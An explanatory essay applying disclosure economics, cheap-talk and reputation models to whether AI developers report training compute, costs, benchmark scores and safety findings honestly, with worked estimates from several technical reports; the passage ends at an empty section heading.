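# When AI developers have incentives to report training costs and capabilities honestly

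## What AI developers claim, who listens and how outsiders can check

Companies and research groups that build large AI models publish figures on how much computing the training took, what it cost, how well the models do on tests and how safe they are. Investors, customers, rivals and regulators act on these figures, mostly without seeing the records behind them. Whether a figure is true, slanted or missing depends a good deal on what the developer stands to gain and how easily others could find out the truth. Outsiders can check some figures with a few minutes' arithmetic, but checking others would require records that the developer keeps private.

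Developers make four kinds of claims. A compute claim gives the amount of calculation used in training. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss open model, reports 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations for the largest version. A cost claim gives the money spent on training. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, estimated that the Italian firm Engineering Group's language model cost €500,000 to train. A capability claim describes what a model can do, usually as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on the successor to the Swiss model, reports that the smaller version scored 89.6 on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows precise instructions. A safety claim describes the harm a model could do or the precautions against it. Safety claims can be unflattering, as in 2025, when several developers added safeguards to new models because they could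 not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### How training works and how to count it

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers set these numbers in two stages. In pre-training, a program adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions across an enormous body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers make the model usable by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding it for good answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and attributes a growing share of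 recent progress to post-training and to extra computing at the time of use.

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. A simple rule gives the total for most language models. To process one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter it uses, so the forward pass, which produces the prediction, costs 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice that, another 4. Hence:

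training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Only the parameters that a token passes through count as "active". This matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks.

The rule is crude but surprisingly accurate. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count. The Swiss model has 70 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its developers reported 6.74 × 10²⁴.

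The same total can also be estimated from GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor, the usual AI chip, in use for one hour. The estimate is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by 3,600 to get seconds, then by the chip's theoretical peak speed, then by utilisation, the share of that peak which the run achieved. Utilisation is always well short of 100%, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and outsiders have to guess it more often than the other numbers. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60%. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs. Some recent runs fall at or below the bottom of both ranges. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady running and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. Anyone who assumed 40%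 for that run would have overestimated its compute by a factor of about two.

Outsiders can estimate EngGPT2's training compute in two ways. The model uses 3 billion parameters per token and was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, which gives 4.5 × 10²² FLOP at six FLOP per parameter per token. Ciarfaglia and colleagues also report 235,000 GPU-hours of pre-training at 21% utilisation, on chips with a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, which gives 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. The two results differ by about a fifth, which is good agreement for this sort of estimate. The reported schedule is also consistent, since at most 512 chips running for about 23 days could supply about 283,000 GPU-hours, more than the 235,000 reported. The developers estimated the cost by pricing the whole pipeline, about 250,000 GPU-hours, at €2 per GPU-hour. That rate is an assumed average, so the calculation doesn't show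 what Engineering Group actually paid.

A price of this kind is a final-run cost, which is the number of GPU-hours used in the final training run multiplied by a rental rate. Development cost is everything the developer spent to produce the model, including experiments, failed runs, staff, data and hardware. It can be several times larger than the final-run cost.

Post-training makes training compute harder to estimate. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers for a program to grade. Generating them takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, which a simple count of training tokens misses. Chips also run less efficiently, and utilisation in EngGPT2's post-training stayed well below 10%. This hardly matters for EngGPT2, which used under 2% of its GPU-hours on post-training, but it matters more for developers who now rely on post-training for much of their progress.

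### Who listens, and which way a figure leans

Whether AI developers benefit from looking cheap or looking big depends on their audience.

| Audience | Slant that helps the developer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Investors whose money it wants | High cost, high capability | Justifies the sum and the valuation |
| Possible new competitors | High cost | Deters them from entering |
| Investors in rival firms | Low cost | Makes the rivals' spending look wasteful |
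| Customers | Low cost, high capability, high safety | Suggests a good product at a low price |
| Engineers it hopes to hire | High or low cost | A big budget attracts; a small one advertises skill |
| Regulators | Low compute, low dangerous capability, high safety | Avoids extra duties |

*Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* (Lyons, 2025) argues that the heads of American laboratories living on venture capital gain from citing the largest plausible training cost, while a self-funded Chinese laboratory short of chips gains from citing the smallest, because it makes the engineers look clever. Lyons, an analyst, offers no evidence that anybody distorted a figure, but one change of emphasis fits the argument. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, had put the cost of training a model at $100 million, with models then in training nearer $1 billion. After the Chinese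 developer DeepSeek published a figure of $5.6 million for its V3 model, a smaller number became more useful to give out, and Amodei said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions. Both of his statements can be true, since they concern different models.

When reporting to regulators, developers have an incentive to understate compute. EU law places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Erben and colleagues' two main worries are that developers will under-report compute to avoid those duties and that some will declare nothing at all. The temptation depends on how close a model is to the threshold. EngGPT2's developers cite their total of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP to show that the duties do not apply to them. The threshold is about 175 times higher, so even a tenfold error would not bring the model over it. The Swiss model is at two-thirds of the threshold,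 close enough that a different way of counting compute could change whether the duties apply.

A developer cannot easily give each audience the figure it would prefer, because a published figure reaches all of them. Cost and compute also both depend on GPU-hours, so if a developer makes a training run look very expensive to investors and very small to regulators, someone could divide one number by the other and notice the mismatch. But the two don't always rise together. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that human-written data is expensive but requires no computing, while machine-generated data is cheap but requires a lot. A developer could choose its mix of the two to stay below a regulatory threshold.

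### False, narrow and missing figures

A developer can make a false statement, which it knows to be wrong; a narrow statement, which is true but covers less than the reader is likely to suppose; or no statement at all. To outsiders, an honest mistake can look the same as a false statement, which is one reason accusations of lying are hard to prove.

Developers can report accurate but incomplete figures without intending to mislead. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on small language models trained entirely on machine-generated text, gives an unusually full account of its computing. Producing the final body of text took about 6,145 GPU-hours, and the whole project, including exploratory attempts, took 16,044. Neither number includes the 81,264 requests that the team sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, to get started. If the paper had given only the first figure, it would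 have been accurate but shown readers well under half of the chip time. The Swiss developers were similarly open about their main run. They reported around 6 million GPU-hours and added that this leaves out failures and downtime. Their estimate of a realistic run, 90 days on 4,096 chips, works out at 8.8 million GPU-hours.

Capability and safety claims can be narrow in the same way. A developer may run a dozen benchmarks and publish only the best four results, or report that testers found no dangerous behaviour without disclosing that the testers had only a few days to look.

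Researchers and regulators disagree about what a complete figure should cover. Casper and colleagues would count nearly everything a developer spends on a project, including abandoned versions and any "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learned from, because developers could use any exemption to hide costs. They would exempt only free public resources and work done solely to reduce risks to society. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models let developers leave out failed experiments, evaluations and the training of a teacher model, and accept estimates within 30%. The disagreement is partly about what the figure is for. Failed experiments add little to what the finished model can do, so a regulator using compute as a rough measure of capability can reasonably ignore them, but a rival who wants to know what it would take to build such a model needs to include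 them.

Developers very often don't fully disclose their training compute, even when they give their models away. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 releases with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. Only two met the demanding full criterion for disclosing the compute of the final training run, though some of the others gave GPU-hours or a compute budget without enough detail on method to pass. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, overall disclosure of pre-training fell 11 times and rose six. Developers sometimes have a respectable reason to withhold details of training, which are trade secrets, but outsiders can't tell whether a missing number is commercially valuable or embarrassing.

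### Ways of checking

Outsiders have six main ways to test a claim. They appear here roughly in order of the cost and access they require.

1. Consistency check: an outsider tests whether the developer's published numbers fit one another and the known limits of the hardware.
2. Re-test: an outsider runs the released model on the same benchmark or a similar one.
3. Forensic study of weights: an outsider examines a model's downloadable parameters for traces of how its developer made it.
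4. Replication: an outsider repeats the published training method to see whether it gives the claimed result.
5. Inside assessment: an outside body judges a claim from confidential data that the developer lets it see.
6. Audited accounts: an accounting firm examines the company's financial statements against its books.

The order is only rough, because repeating a very large training run would cost far more than any assessment but needs nobody's permission if the method is public.

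Consistency checks are easy to run but catch only large discrepancies. Erben and colleagues note that parameter-based and hardware-based estimates of compute for an honestly reported training run can differ by a factor of two, and suggest that regulators treat a gap of more than ten as evidence of non-compliance. A developer could therefore exaggerate well beyond the normal discrepancy without crossing that threshold. They also concede that the method would not detect fraud, because a developer can invent numbers that agree. Each additional figure makes a consistent set harder to invent, and they propose adding energy use and the records of cloud companies that rent out the chips. When a developer publishes nothing about training, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores by comparing the model with others whose compute is known, though this is less reliable where data or training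 methods differ.

Outsiders can re-test or forensically study only what a developer has released. To check the rest, they need the developer to give them access, and they need money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading developers' safety and security claims, describes four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level lasts from a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an estimate the paper calls very uncertain. The auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. An audit at the next level takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. Auditors would see samples of training logs and records of computing use, and would repeat some of the company's internal tests, which should expose a developer that had published only its favourable results. Both levels can catch mistakes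 but are much less likely to catch deliberate deception. The two levels meant to rule out deception were not yet feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026. Such assessments are also mostly voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues observe that developers have substantial influence over when they happen, what they cover and whether anyone publishes the results.

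## When disclosure theory predicts honesty, silence or lies

When a developer leaves out a figure, readers may suspect that it was bad. Since about 1980 economists have studied how far that suspicion pushes firms towards honesty, mostly in markets for company shares and consumer goods. Their models predict when a firm will publish the truth, keep quiet or lie. The predictions depend on a few conditions that differ a great deal from one AI claim to another.

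In these one-shot models, a developer makes a claim or stays silent, readers respond, and the two never deal with each other again. A developer that expects to face the same readers for years has further reasons to be honest. In most of the models, the developer knows its product's quality, which is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Readers know only the range. They pay what they expect the quality to be, and the developer wants the highest price. Quality can stand for a test score, safety or the cheapness of training, as long as readers want more of it.

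### Why silence can collapse

Suppose each developer can either publish its true quality for free or say nothing, and readers can check whatever is published. If nobody published, readers would pay the average, 0.5, for every product, so every developer above 0.5 would do better to publish. Readers would then work out that the developers still silent have qualities between 0 and 0.5, and would pay them only 0.25. The better half of the silent group would then have a reason to publish, and so on.

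| Round | Quality of silent developers | Price readers pay for silence | Who publishes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | Those above 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | Those from 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 | Those from 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.125 | 0.0625 | Those from 0.0625 to 0.125 |

After ten rounds, fewer than one developer in a thousand is still silent, and in the end only a developer with a quality of zero has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unraveling. The rounds only illustrate the reasoning, since developers and readers who can reason this way will reach the final outcome at once.

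The same result follows from one line of algebra. Let T be the threshold below which developers stay silent. A developer exactly at T must be indifferent between publishing, which earns T, and silence, which earns the average of everything from 0 to T, or T/2. The two are equal only when T is zero. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* shows that the result also holds when some qualities are more likely than others. For any continuous spread of qualities, the average of a group is lower than its best member, so the best silent developer always prefers to publish.

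Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version. He describes his argument as essentially that of the economist Sanford Grossman, whose paper on warranties and disclosure also came out in 1981. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and wants the buyer to buy as much as possible. The salesman can be vague but can't say anything false. If the product scores 75 in a test, he may say that it scores at least 60, but not at least 80.

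Milgrom proves that a buyer who understands how salesmen behave learns everything that matters about a product, however the salesman words the report. The report must leave the buyer thinking at least as well of the product as the full truth would, because otherwise the salesman would have told the full truth. So the buyer's estimates are never too low. Because the buyer understands how salesmen behave, those estimates are also right on average across all the products that might be on offer. None can be too high, since others would then have to be too low to balance them. The buyer therefore takes "at least 60" to mean 60.

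Unraveling needs four conditions:

- Readers can check what the developer publishes, so it can leave things out but can't lie.
- Publishing costs the developer nothing.
- Readers treat silence as bad news.
- Everyone knows that the developer has the information.

Milgrom's version of the first condition is very demanding, because the buyer must be able to check both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of a benchmark table can seldom check whether the developer reported everything, because they don't know how many benchmarks it ran.

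A second result in the same article bears on such tables. Milgrom supposes that the buyer has time to take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. If a developer runs twelve unrelated benchmarks on which any score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the best four scores will average about 81, while all twelve will average about 50. Readers who know that there were twelve can correct for the selection, but others could easily take 81 as typical. Milgrom mentions the case where the salesman can hide how much data there is, but doesn't explore it.

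Unraveling also requires readers to agree on which news would be bad. They don't agree about training compute, since a high figure worries regulators and a low one disappoints investors. A developer with both in its audience can't tell whether they will take its silence as a sign of a high figure or a low one.

### When publishing has a cost

Publishing is rarely free for an AI developer. A detailed account of a training run can help rivals copy it, or give a copyright owner evidence for a lawsuit. Robert Verrecchia added a cost of this kind to the model in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Call the cost k. A developer at the threshold now earns T − k by publishing and, as before, T/2 by staying silent. It is indifferent when

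T − k = T/2, which gives T = 2k

If the cost of publishing, k, is 0.15, developers with a quality below 0.30 stay silent, and readers pay 0.15 for their products. A developer at 0.25 is better than readers think, but it would net only 0.10 by publishing, so it stays silent and accepts 0.15. If k reaches 0.5, no developer publishes.

Readers correctly value the silent products at 0.15 on average, but they can't tell a product worth 0.29 from one worth 0.01. They learn from silence only that the developer isn't in the top 70%, which is much less damning than what they could conclude when publishing was free.

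Developers as a group would be better off if none of them could publish. Readers pay 0.5 on average whatever anybody discloses, so the 70% who publish each spend 0.15 just to move money between developers. Smith points out that a firm in this position would prefer to commit in advance to never disclosing. That isn't necessarily good for society, because others may gain what a firm loses by revealing its secrets.

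Smith also reports a common criticism of the model, that the cost of disclosure should depend on what the firm discloses. That cost depends largely on whether the news would also help competitors. If a developer has a contract for unusually cheap chips, announcing it may discourage rivals, so the developer has reason to do so. If it announces that a cheap training method works, rivals learn that they could do the same. Publishing then does the developer the most harm when the result is best. In a model by Alfred Wagenhofer (1990), a firm may publish only middling results and hide both its best and its worst, so its silence doesn't necessarily mean failure.

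Some evidence suggests that real firms withhold information for such reasons. Smith cites work by Verrecchia and Weber (2006) on companies that black out parts of the contracts they must file with the American securities regulator, where managers clearly know what the contracts contain. Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021) found that managers on conference calls with investors sometimes refuse to answer questions about sums of money, places and dates, which they attribute to a wish to protect commercially sensitive information. In both cases, some of the hidden facts may simply have been embarrassing.

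### When the developer may not know

Unraveling can also fail when publishing is free. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as annual earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that the market can't be sure the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988) extended this idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

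Suppose a developer has a one-half chance of knowing its quality, and has no way to prove ignorance if it doesn't know. Readers who meet silence must consider two possibilities. The developer may know nothing, which has a weight of ½ and an average quality of ½. Or it may know that its quality is below the threshold T, which has a weight of T/2 and an average quality of T/2. The value of silence is the weighted average of the two, and a developer at the threshold must be indifferent between that and T:

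T = (½ × ½ + T/2 × T/2) ÷ (½ + T/2)

Multiplying out gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A developer that knows its quality is 0.3 can therefore stay silent and be valued at 0.41. Developers that don't know their quality have products worth 0.5 on average, but readers value them at only 0.41 because some silent developers are hiding low quality. About 71% of all developers are silent in this example, and roughly three in ten of those know their quality is low.

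A little doubt has a surprisingly large effect. If the chance that the developer knows is q, the same steps give

T = √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q))

When readers are 90% sure that the developer knows its quality (q = 90%), the threshold is still 0.24. Even at 99%, the bottom 9% of informed developers can stay silent, because readers see a 1% chance that a developer doesn't know its quality. Duke University (2025) lecture notes on these models call what silent firms receive a "benefit of doubt", and also use the phrase for firms with disclosure costs.

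How much doubt is reasonable depends on the claim. A developer that has paid for a training run knows roughly how many GPU-hours it used, so ignorance is a poor explanation for silence about compute. Ignorance is a much better explanation for silence about dangerous capabilities, because the developer may not have run the test. Smith makes a similar distinction among ordinary companies. Managers must know something worthwhile about their own earnings, so disclosure costs better explain silence about earnings. A drug company, however, may be waiting for trial results that arrive at a time outsiders can't predict, so the model with uncertain information suits it well.

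Jung and Kwon also suggest a way to catch a firm that has been hiding information. Suppose a silent developer knows that its quality is 0.3, and an independent test then persuades readers that it is only 0.2. The developer now gains by publishing, since its figure is higher than readers believe. If it quickly produces a result that predates the test, readers learn that it had been withholding the result, because a developer that hadn't known its quality would have needed time to run the experiment.

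### Claims that nobody can check

The discussion so far has assumed that a developer can hide the truth but not misstate it. That assumption fails for many statements about AI. For example, a laboratory can say at no expense that its unreleased model is far ahead of its rivals, and outsiders can't test the claim. Economists call such statements cheap talk.

If the developer wants readers to think as highly of it as possible, they learn nothing from cheap talk. Any claim that raised their opinion would help a bad developer as much as a good one, so both would make it and readers would learn to ignore it. Cheap talk can be informative only if the speaker would sometimes rather not exaggerate. A developer selling to businesses may be in that position, because it wants customers to think its model is somewhat better than it is, but not so much better that they buy it for work it can't do and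 then demand refunds.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their standard example, the truth x is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Readers choose a response, such as how much to rely on the product, and want it to equal x. The developer wants it to equal x + b, where b is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the response and the one it wanted.

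Exact reports can't stay credible if the developer has even a small bias toward exaggeration. If readers believed every number, a developer with a true value of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 would report 0.6. Readers would adjust for this, and the developer would exaggerate more. A coarse report can stay credible because the only exaggeration available is too large to benefit the developer.

Suppose there are just two messages, "low" for qualities below some point s and "high" for the rest. Readers who hear "low" respond with s/2, the average of the lower group. Those who hear "high" respond with (1 + s)/2. A developer exactly at s must find the two equally good, which means that its preferred response, s + b, lies halfway between them:

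s + b = (1 + 2s)/4, which gives s = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the split between "low" and "high" comes at 0.3. Readers respond to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. A developer at 0.2 would like a response of 0.3. It truthfully says "low" because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. Three messages would work only with a bias below 1/12, or about 0.083. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the split point falls to zero and the developer can't send an informative message.

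A bias of 0.1 therefore reduces a continuous scale to a choice between two words. This may partly explain why uncheckable statements about AI use broad terms such as "frontier" or "low risk", and it suggests that readers shouldn't attach much meaning to a precise number that nobody can check. Even the coarse equilibrium isn't guaranteed, because there is another in which readers ignore everything the developer says, so the developer has no reason to say anything useful.

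### When lying has a price

Most claims can be checked, but only partly. A developer that inflates a figure may face a lawsuit, an employee who leaks the real number, or the work of keeping a false story straight. Navin Kartik added deterrents of this kind to the cheap-talk model in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009). Applied to developers, his model predicts that they will exaggerate even though readers expect it and discount what they hear.

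A simplified version shows why developers keep exaggerating even when readers expect it. Suppose a developer gains 1 for each unit of quality that readers believe it has, and loses 5e² from an exaggeration of size e. The loss from exaggerating slightly more is 10e per unit, which equals the gain of 1 when e is 0.1, so the developer exaggerates by 0.1. If readers anticipate this and subtract 0.1 from every claim, the developer's best exaggeration is still 0.1, because an honest report would make it look 0.1 worse than it is. Readers then judge quality correctly, and developers bear the loss from exaggerating without looking any better than they are.

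This correction fails near the top of the scale. If scores are capped at 100%, developers with true scores of 97% and 99% may both report 100%, and readers can't tell them apart. It also fails if some developers mind lying more than others and readers don't know which ones do. Readers would then discount honest reports too much and dishonest ones too little.

For a single lie, the calculation is simpler. A developer that cares only about expected profit gains by lying when

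gain > detection probability × penalty

The penalty for lying must include everything the developer loses if exposed, including any part of the gain it has to give back. Suppose an inflated score would bring in an extra $50 million of investment and has a 20% chance of being exposed. The lie pays unless exposure costs the developer more than $250 million. If the chance of exposure rises to 80%, a penalty of $62.5 million is enough. Exposure may cost very little if it comes after the investors have paid and the founders have sold their shares.

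Bigger lies are usually more likely to be detected. Under the tenfold threshold that Erben and colleagues proposed for compute estimates, a developer that understates its compute by a factor of three is much less likely to be caught than one that understates it by a factor of thirty.

Random audits make lies more likely to be caught without requiring anyone to check every claim. A developer that knows auditors will check only its benchmark scores can report those honestly and lie about its costs, but if they might check any claim, it has to be able to defend all of them. Auditors can do better by checking the most flattering claims most often.

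Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, worked out how often. Their example is a home exam in which students report their own scores and a teacher can call some of them in to sit it again. The teacher sets a floor γ, and gives anyone who reports a score at or below it a grade of γ without checking. A student who reports a higher score t faces a re-test with probability

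(t − γ) ÷ (t + ξ)

Here a student caught lying gets a grade of −ξ. The fraction's numerator is what a liar gains over the safe grade, and its denominator is what a liar loses if caught, so this is the rule for a single lie with its two sides set equal. No student gains by lying, and honest students never receive less than they deserve.

Under this formula, weaker penalties require more re-tests. If the floor is 0.3 and a student claims 0.9, the chance of a re-test must be 67% when the worst penalty is a grade of zero, but only about 10% when a liar's grade can go down to −5. If every true score is equally likely, the teacher must re-test about 34% of all students under the mild penalty and about 4% under the harsh one. The floor also makes grades less accurate, because students who deserve less than 0.3 still get 0.3. If the teacher lowers the floor to zero while the worst penalty is a grade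 of zero, every student with a score above zero needs a re-test. Meir and colleagues prove that no other scheme that meets their conditions does better on both accuracy and the number of checks.

The same arithmetic applies to AI developers. A regulator has to audit more often to get the same honesty when the law caps penalties or a start-up's assets limit the fine it can pay. Brundage and colleagues estimate that audits cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so frequent auditing is expensive. The formula also assumes that a re-test always returns the true score, but a language model's score can vary slightly between runs. An auditor who punished every mismatch would therefore punish honest developers too. Meir and colleagues offer schemes for noisy tests, though they can't show that these are the best possible.

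*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) found that whether more outside information helps readers depends on which kind of cost the developer faces. Where hiding or falsifying information is costly, a well-informed outsider tends to make the developer more honest, because readers will probably learn the truth anyway and the developer gains less from deceiving them. Where publishing is costly, an outsider can make the developer disclose less. A developer with a good result may save itself the expense by leaving an independent tester to discover it. The paper shows that readers can then end up knowing less than they would have without the tester.

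### Readers who don't punish silence

Every prediction of unraveling relies on sceptical readers. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) used a laboratory game between a sender and a receiver to test whether people are sceptical enough. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was higher. The game met the other conditions for unraveling, since senders couldn't lie, reporting was free and receivers knew that the sender had seen the number. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should have reported it, and receivers should have taken silence to mean 1.

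Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, and guessed higher than the withheld numbers justified. Senders seem to have anticipated this. When Jin and colleagues asked them what they expected receivers to do, their answers were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. So withholding numbers in this experiment was largely a sensible response to receivers who weren't suspicious enough.

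The disclosure model can show how far such readers change things. Suppose a share α of readers take silence to mean nothing and pay the overall average of 0.5. The rest are sceptical and pay T/2, the true average of the silent group. If the developer receives the average of what its readers would pay, the threshold satisfies

T = α/2 + (1 − α) × T/2, which gives T = α/(1 + α)

If no readers are credulous, the threshold is zero and every developer discloses (complete unraveling). If a quarter of readers are credulous, the bottom fifth of developers stay silent, and if half are, the bottom third do. In that last case, credulous readers pay 0.5 for the silent developers' products, which are worth 0.17 on average, even though the sceptical readers aren't fooled.

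Credulous readers also increase the effect of disclosure costs. With a cost of 0.15 and only sceptical readers, the bottom 30% of developers stay silent. If half the readers are credulous, the bottom 53% do. A developer that complains about the commercial risk of publishing may be truthful about the risk and still benefit mainly from readers who don't question its silence.

Jin and colleagues found that receivers trusted silence too much when they lacked repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to interpret silence if they keep finding out what it hid. Buyers of AI services have few chances to learn this way, because a customer who never sees the missing safety test or the unpublished benchmark score can't discover that the silence meant bad news. An article on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A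 simple way to do that for AI is to publish a standard list of figures with the gaps marked, as Islam and Zaman did for open-weight models. Readers can then see which figures are missing and ask why. A rule requiring every developer to publish the figures would also protect readers who never look at the list.

Outside the laboratory, some firms are more forthcoming than the models predict. Listed companies often publish forecasts that their earnings will disappoint, although a manager who cared only about keeping that day's share price high would stay quiet. Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020), whose work Smith summarises, fitted disclosure models to data on managers' forecasts and found that the models couldn't explain how often managers forecast bad news. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for openness, or may fear that shareholders will sue them for withholding bad news.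 These motives are weaker for an AI developer that has no public shareholders and expects to need its readers' trust only once.

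## How far a developer's reputation can keep it honest

AI developers publish new figures with almost every model, and many of the same investors, customers and journalists read them each time. Readers who discover a lie can stop believing the developer's later figures, so a lie that would benefit a developer if it published only once may not benefit it here. How well this deters lying depends mostly on how much the developer cares about its future and how soon outsiders would catch the lie.

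### Weighing one lie against future trust

Suppose readers' trust is worth π to a developer in every period, through higher sales and cheaper capital. The developer values a dollar next period at δ dollars now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. In any period, it can lie for a one-time gain of g. Outsiders catch the lie with probability q, and if they do, nobody believes the developer from the next period on.

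The trust that a caught liar loses is worth δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on, which adds up to δπ/(1 − δ). Multiplying by q gives the expected loss, so the developer stays honest when

g ≤ qδπ/(1 − δ)

The table shows the largest gain from lying that a developer would turn down if trust is worth 10 per period. The last column assumes that outsiders need four periods, rather than one, to expose the lie.

| Discount factor δ | Chance of detection q | Limit on g, exposure after one period | Limit on g, exposure after four periods |
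|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 45 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.6 |

Poor detection and impatience similarly weaken the deterrent against misreporting. A patient developer that outsiders catch one time in twenty is about as tempted to misreport as an impatient one caught half the time. Slow detection hardly matters to the patient developer but removes nearly all of the deterrent for the impatient one.

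The discount factor also reflects the chance that the developer won't survive to benefit from its reputation. A start-up that would value next year at 0.9 if it were sure to survive, but has a 40% chance by its own estimate of running out of money first, has a discount factor of 0.54. A funding round can therefore weaken the incentive to be honest in two ways. It raises g, because a lot of money may depend on one figure, and it lowers δ if the firm will close without the money. Investors can offset this by inspecting the firm's records before they pay, which raises q.

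Founders who are about to sell their shares may discount the future much more heavily than the company does, because the new owners will bear most of any later loss of trust. Managers also have little reason to protect customers' trust in later years if they think the race is nearly over and whoever first builds a much stronger system will win the market for good.

Competition can also make lying more tempting while developers are still racing to be first. Shahanaghi (2022) modelled news organisations that want to report a story before their rivals but also want readers to find them credible. In the model, some publish without evidence because readers can't detect a fake report at the time. This is especially likely once they have established their credibility, and competition makes it worse. An AI developer that announces a result before it has finished testing faces much the same choice,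 though outsiders can often test a released model afterwards.

A developer can have more reason to be honest when it has several audiences. Suppose investors' trust and customers' trust are each worth 10 per period. If only investors would react to a lie, the limit is 45, so the developer gains by telling them a lie worth 60. If customers would also hear about it and stop believing the developer, the limit rises to 90 and the developer no longer gains from the lie. The limit rises only if both audiences learn of the lie and care about it.

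### When readers don't know what kind of firm they face

The honesty condition assumes that nobody knows when the game will end. If everyone knew which announcement would be the last, the developer would have no reason to protect its reputation when making it, and would lie if lying helped. Readers would expect this and ignore that announcement. The developer would then have no reason to protect its reputation in the announcement before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier announcement.

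The economist Reinhard Selten had found this problem in a game about a chain store that faces possible competitors in one town after another. Fighting a competitor with a price war costs the store 1, but the store gains more than 1 from each town that competitors avoid. Reasoning backward from the last town implies that the store never fights, even though it seems sensible to fight early and frighten off the rest.

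In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed that the result changes if competitors see even a small chance that the store likes price wars. An ordinary store then fights too, because giving in once would reveal that it doesn't like them. Suppose a competitor that enters gains as much if the store gives in as it loses if the store fights. Even if competitors see only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store likes fighting, they stay out while more than ten towns remain. Near the last town, an ordinary store starts to give in some of the time.

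The store that likes fighting corresponds to an AI developer that would never publish a false figure, whatever it could gain. If readers think such developers might exist, an ordinary developer that is patient enough has a reason to behave like one until it nears the end of the game. When an avoided town is worth 2, Kreps and Wilson's reputation effect collapses if the store's discount factor, δ, is below one-third. This is the same as the honesty condition with certain detection. The store saves 1 by giving in and loses at most 2δ/(1 − δ), which is less than 1 when δ is below one-third.

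In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982), Milgrom and Roberts reached similar results by supposing that competitors suspect a store of following a simple rule, such as always fighting them. They found that a firm will pay more for a reputation when it expects to use it more often. Frequent releases therefore give a developer more reason to report honestly, as long as it expects many more of them.

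Both models assume that everyone sees what the firm did in earlier rounds. That is realistic for price wars, but readers of an AI developer's cost figures may never learn whether the earlier ones were true. Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that the reputation effect can survive even if every competitor knows that the store is ordinary, provided they aren't sure that the others know. This extension suits a market with many audiences. A developer may tell the truth even to a journalist who is privately convinced it would lie for enough money, because other readers might still believe it is honest.

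### How long it takes to earn belief

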